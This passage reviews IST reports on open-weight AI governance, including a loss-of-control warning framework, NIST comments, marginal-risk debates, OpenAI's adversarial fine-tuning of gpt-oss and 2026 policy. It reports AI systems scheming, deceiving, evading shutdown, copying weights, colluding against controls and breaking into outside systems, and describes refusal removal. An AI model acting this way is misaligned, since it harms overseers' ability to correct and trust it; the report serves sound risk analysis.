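
The only passage on openness in *Part 1* concerns operating systems. The CrowdStrike update could crash Windows because Microsoft gives trusted outside companies deep access to the system, whereas Apple does not give such access to macOS. *Part 1* concludes that, in general, users must trade customisation against control. The case is quite a loose analogy for AI models, because Microsoft lets selected companies run software inside Windows but does not give the public a copy to modify.

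### Thirty-nine strategies

The second part, *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025), is more practical. It lists 39 strategies, 22 technical and 17 about policy, keeps Kangeter's seven stages, and tags each strategy with the types of failure it might prevent. It recommends that developers get valid consent at the data stage and publish a "data card" describing their sources. During training, they should set safety benchmarks that a model must pass before deployment. Companies that deploy AI should log what the system does, keep a human involved in high-risk decisions, and have a plan for shutting it down in an emergency.

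IST does not expect anyone to adopt all 39 measures. It wants companies to choose according to the use and the risk, so that a hospital does more than a games studio. It also highlights nine broader recommendations, such as staff training and strong cybersecurity. IST warns that an unintended consequence is not always a compliance failure, which is hard to reconcile with the broad category of performance failure in *Part 1*.

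In much of the report, IST tries to persuade companies that compliance is good for business, suggesting that it reduces the risk of fines, attracts staff and investors, and helps to win government contracts. The report cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled their profit impact from AI compared with those without one. This is weak evidence for the strategies, since well-run companies may be better both at responsible AI and at profiting from AI.

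Tkeshelashvili and Saade cite Brammer only for the definition of capability overhang and do not use the seven access levels. This omission matters for strategies such as query limits, activity logs and emergency shutdown, because whoever runs the model has to apply them on the server. That is normally the developer if the model is offered through an API, but it is whoever downloaded the model if the weights are open. A bank running a downloaded model can apply all three strategies and may have good reasons to, but a criminal group won't. The list is therefore useful for responsible companies at any access level, but it does little about the malicious users who were the main concern in 2024.

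### Advice to NIST

In March 2025 IST had an opportunity to bring this work to the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for comments on the second draft of its voluntary guidelines for managing the misuse of foundation models. Kelly, IST's chief trust officer, replied in *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025).

He made four main requests:

- NIST should reconsider its use of a lifecycle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose stages overlap and need not come in order. IST considered its own seven stages more useful for deciding when to apply a measure.
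- The guidelines should discuss AI agents, which can act with less human involvement. As agents respond to each other and to earlier decisions, it becomes harder to connect the outcome with what the original deployer intended, and so to decide who is liable.
- NIST should treat an AI model itself as a possible insider threat, because a capable agent with authorised access might drift from its task or even collude with other agents to get around controls.
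- A new Practice 6.6 should tell developers to check whether their efforts against misuse work, study the cases they missed and share the lessons.

The last request is the most concrete, and any list of safeguards would have an obvious gap without it. But Practice 6.6 works only if a developer can see misuse, which is much harder once people run the model on their own machines.

Kelly submitted material from four IST reports but left out the 2023 report. The letter makes no recommendation on open weights, even though the guidelines were about misuse and IST had spent six months studying how access affects misuse. Its closest reference to the subject is a citation of Kangeter's report, whose subtitle includes "Implications of Openness."

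### Loss of control

The most recent report, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), again covers the risk that Brammer called taking the human out of the loop. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

The working group had proposed loss of control as a topic in April 2025. Its members thought AI labs were studying the details while policymakers barely knew what the term meant. IST ran two tabletop exercises that seemed to confirm this. But Congress was beginning to take an interest. That September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced a bill that listed loss of control among the possible AI incidents for the Department of Energy to evaluate.

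The authors borrow a method called indications and warning, which intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest trouble, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators
- deception
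- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to work in training
- drift in a model's behaviour over time

In 2023 the working group said that no known study had identified human-out-of-the-loop outcomes. By 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported that all seven indicators had appeared across experiments, academic research and deployed systems. Their examples include models that rewrote their own instructions to preserve their goals, copied their weights to other servers and got around shutdown mechanisms. This evidence gives the risk a much firmer basis than the "best estimate" behind the 2023 ratings, though it does not show that humans have lost control.

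The framework then has warning levels. The authors call them five levels but number them from 0 to 5, which makes six.

| Warning level | What researchers or users have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in deployed systems, with a consistent pattern |
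| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale and few ways to contain it |

If the indicators have already appeared in deployed systems, the world is past Level 1. It is harder to tell how far past, because the definition of Level 4 is unclear about whether one of its four conditions is enough or all must hold. For example, a single laboratory test might show three indicators and some concealment without harming anyone. The ambiguity would matter a good deal if governments or companies tied emergency measures to the levels.

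These levels track how much worrying behaviour people have seen. They are unrelated to the seven levels of access, despite the similar numbering, and none of the definitions mentions how the developer released the model. Access would still affect whether a developer notices such behaviour and how it can respond. A developer can watch a hosted model for signs of scheming and switch it off. If the same behaviour appears in a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer may never hear about it and cannot stop it. Incidents with open models could therefore be undercounted at the levels where the framework relies on them.

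Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. They offer a way to monitor the risk and leave specific measures to reduce it for later publications.

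## Objections, rival approaches and the evidence since 2023

Bommasani and colleagues published their Stanford brief on governing open models on 13 December 2023, the same day as the IST report. They argued that the critical question was marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to the risk that already exists from closed models or from older technology such as search engines. They found that the evidence on this was quite limited. This is a serious objection to the risk matrix, because a policymaker can't tell from a rating of "high" how much danger would go away if the developer kept the model closed.

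The matrix provides a partial answer. It rates open and closed models side by side, and its risk rating for malicious use rises from low-medium for a query API to medium-high for a non-gated download. But it does not compare these risks with those in a world that has search engines and no foundation models, and the size of the rise is the working group's judgment.

### Testing one cell: phishing

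Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Here they are for one part of the malicious use rating at Level 5, a scammer who writes phishing emails with a downloaded model:

1. Identify the threat. The scammer has little technical skill and uses the model to tailor emails to each victim.
2. Establish the existing risk. Scammers were sending personalised emails long before language models, so an analyst needs to know how many people already fall for them.
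3. Examine existing defences. Email services filter suspicious messages and operating systems block some harmful files, whoever or whatever wrote the email.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The model would have to get more emails past those defences, or deceive more people, than the scammer could manage alone or with a hosted chatbot. A hosted chatbot may refuse an openly criminal request, but many phishing emails look like ordinary business emails.
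5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, for example by using AI to improve the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The answer might change if models became cheap enough to hold long conversations with thousands of victims.

Evidence is lacking for the fourth step. When Kapoor and colleagues scored a 2023 phishing study by Hazell, they found that it fully covered only the first step, partly covered existing risk and ease of defence, and left out the other three. Six of the seven misuse studies they scored were incomplete. They stressed that such gaps don't make a study wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increase the risk. The medium-high rating for phishing might therefore be correct, but nobody had shown that it was.

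The marginal risk is very different for other kinds of misuse. People can fine-tune open image models to make sexual images of a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from this to be considerable and the available defences weak. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low in early 2024, assuming that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. IST gives malicious use a single rating, which does not show these differences.

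### Why thin evidence may still justify caution

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can observe the effects, and marginal risk is hard to measure in advance. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover "unknown unknowns". Analysts also need to agree on a baseline, which is often difficult, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The same paper cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests could prove a system dangerous but could not prove it safe.

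Mistakes are also harder to correct with open models because, as Kapoor and colleagues agree, release is irreversible. Another problem with relying on marginal risk alone is that each open model becomes part of the existing technology against which developers compare the next one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warned that a series of releases could raise risk to dangerous levels even if no single release made a clear difference. They recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well.

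These are good reasons not to treat low marginal risk as permission to release a model, but they don't make the matrix's ratings more accurate. The main disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is poor. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to establish significant marginal risk before intervening further, whereas Brammer leans towards restraint. Restraint makes more sense when the plausible outcome is worse, and how bad it could be depends on what the model can do.

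### Capability and benefits

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues focused on capability, which the matrix ignores. They thought open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. But they expected some future models to be too risky to open-source, at least at first, because those models might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought such a model might become safe to release later, as society's defences improved.

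Three people who co-wrote the paper also contributed to the IST report, so the working group had access to this argument. A matrix with separate ratings for weak and highly capable models would have been larger but a better guide to any particular release.

In 2023 the argument was mostly about future models. Seger and colleagues defined a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often at or above human level. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model that could have won a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the threat-actor paper. Some developers now restrict access when a model's capabilities pass a threshold. Anthropic, the paper's example, withheld its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns.

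Brammer discusses the benefits of openness but does not rate them, so a developer cannot use the matrix to judge whether a risk is worth taking. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies can adapt an open model using confidential data without sending that data to the developer, that researchers can study a version the developer won't suddenly retire, and that more people get to decide what a model should and shouldn't do. But Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks either.

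Seger and colleagues come closer to a way to make the decision. They take three of the main benefits claimed for openness (outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI) and ask whether less risky arrangements could achieve them. Auditors, for example, could study a model through structured access. They acknowledge that these alternatives have shortcomings, which may seem more serious to a researcher who depends on a company's permission than to the company.

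Rating benefits as well as risks could reverse part of the matrix's ordering. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data to study how a model picks up and amplifies bias, and Level 6 provides that data while Level 5 may not. Since Brammer gives little reason to think the extra components make misuse easier, a fully open release might be better on balance than releasing only the weights.

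Solaiman and colleagues argue that access depends on more than release, which is a more basic objection. They compared two open-weight models with two closed ones in early 2025 and found that users could fine-tune all four and reach them through an API.

In the phishing example, this means the scammer would not need to buy expensive chips to run DeepSeek v3, because its API charged $1.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with $30 for GPT-4. Whoever hosts the model can monitor that use, much as at Level 2, but a banned scammer can move to another host or a private copy. Solaiman and colleagues describe access more accurately than IST does, but they provide no ratings, and a policymaker may struggle to turn their long list of variables into a rule.

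### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, far more than the $200 it took to remove Llama 2's refusals. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero while preserving its general capabilities. They then trained versions of it on hacking challenges and on biology problems with a web browser.

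The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of four biology benchmarks and worse on the other three. It scored below o3 in cybersecurity, and neither model completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the altered model did not reach "High", its category for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well.

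The threat-actor paper puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points behind o3 on a biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, while Wallace and colleagues put their altered version one point ahead on tacit knowledge. The two figures may describe the model before and after the extra training. The threat-actor paper also reports that the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. However, that test was multiple-choice, and gpt-oss remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

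This is much better evidence than the framework had for its malicious use row in 2023, because the researchers tested a deliberately altered model and compared it with both open and closed ones. But OpenAI was judging its own product, most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and the researchers did not give rival open models the same extra training. Comparing the model with o3 also made the result look more reassuring, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product released the month before, as High in biology.

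The tests are also relevant to capability overhang, which Brammer rates three steps higher once people can download a model, largely because they can fine-tune it. OpenAI's extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and part of the gain in biology came from removing refusals. This is mild evidence against such a large increase, but it covers only one model and abilities that OpenAI was looking for, not unforeseen ones.

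### How far behind open models are

The gpt-oss result was unlikely to hold for long if other open models were improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December.

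In cybersecurity the lag seems somewhat longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, a US government testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed this among Epoch AI's new findings that October.

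Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. On these figures, that advantage lasts about half a year. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability in two closed models in April 2026, and by October open models roughly matched the closed models of that spring, so defenders have had little time to prepare.

Because open models lag behind closed ones, they do not set the upper limit of risk. The most dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models, and several of these models have caused problems at access levels where the matrix's risk ratings are low.

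### The low ratings for closed models

Hosted models remain useful to propagandists. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research organisation in Latin America and to forge leaked documents, as Antoniuk (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

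Like the 2024 influence operations that Kangeter cited, the case supports developers keeping control of a model after release. But it is weak evidence about which access level has more misuse, because developers see very little of what happens outside their own servers, and published cases will therefore tend to involve hosted models.

The agent incidents of 2026 are a bigger problem for the matrix. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a news report on US policy. A model in training is normally at Level 0, where Brammer rates the human-out-of-the-loop risk as low. Yet these models caused harm without any outsider downloading or fine-tuning them.

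Brammer may still be right that the risk rises with access, since incidents are harder to detect and stop when people run private copies of a model. But a rating of "low" now seems to understate the risk from a capable closed agent, and keeping the weights private is not enough to contain one.

Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points seem fair, but the matrix doesn't account for Delangue's.

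The race row has a similar problem. Brammer rates query APIs low partly because working backwards from a model's outputs is expensive. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, says Anthropic reported in October 2026 that others had made industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities through API requests. If Anthropic is right, some rivals consider the expense worthwhile. The attempts don't show that any lab neglected safety as a result, which is the risk the row is supposed to measure.

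### What governments did

Governments have mostly declined to restrict open weights. The NTIA recommended in July 2024 that the US government monitor the risks instead of imposing restrictions, and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models.

In August 2026 the White House showed technology companies a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models before release. People familiar with the policy said the framework would exempt open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua reported that the tests would cover closed US models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that open models might face review later if they made a breakthrough.

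The exemption is almost the opposite of what the matrix would suggest. Testing before release is most valuable for open models, because the developer can't recall them afterwards. If officials wait for a breakthrough to become apparent after release, the review will come too late for that model. The exemption still makes some sense if capability is the main concern, since closed models are ahead, and a voluntary US scheme would have little influence over Chinese developers.

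The US government also debated going as far as a ban but decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Anthropic and Nvidia had opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Zhou describes narrower US measures against Chinese models, including bans on government procurement. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access, citing lower costs among the benefits, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

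The European Union's AI Act considers both openness and capability. It exempts providers of open models from some documentation duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of the computing used) poses such a risk. The amount of computing used in training is an imperfect proxy for capability, but it lets the law treat two equally open models differently, which IST's matrix cannot do.

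There is little sign that the IST report influenced these decisions. Wallace and colleagues do not cite it when explaining how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and the threat-actor paper adapts its access spectrum from Bommasani and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers may have read Brammer's work, but there is no documented case of a government adopting the gradient or the matrix.
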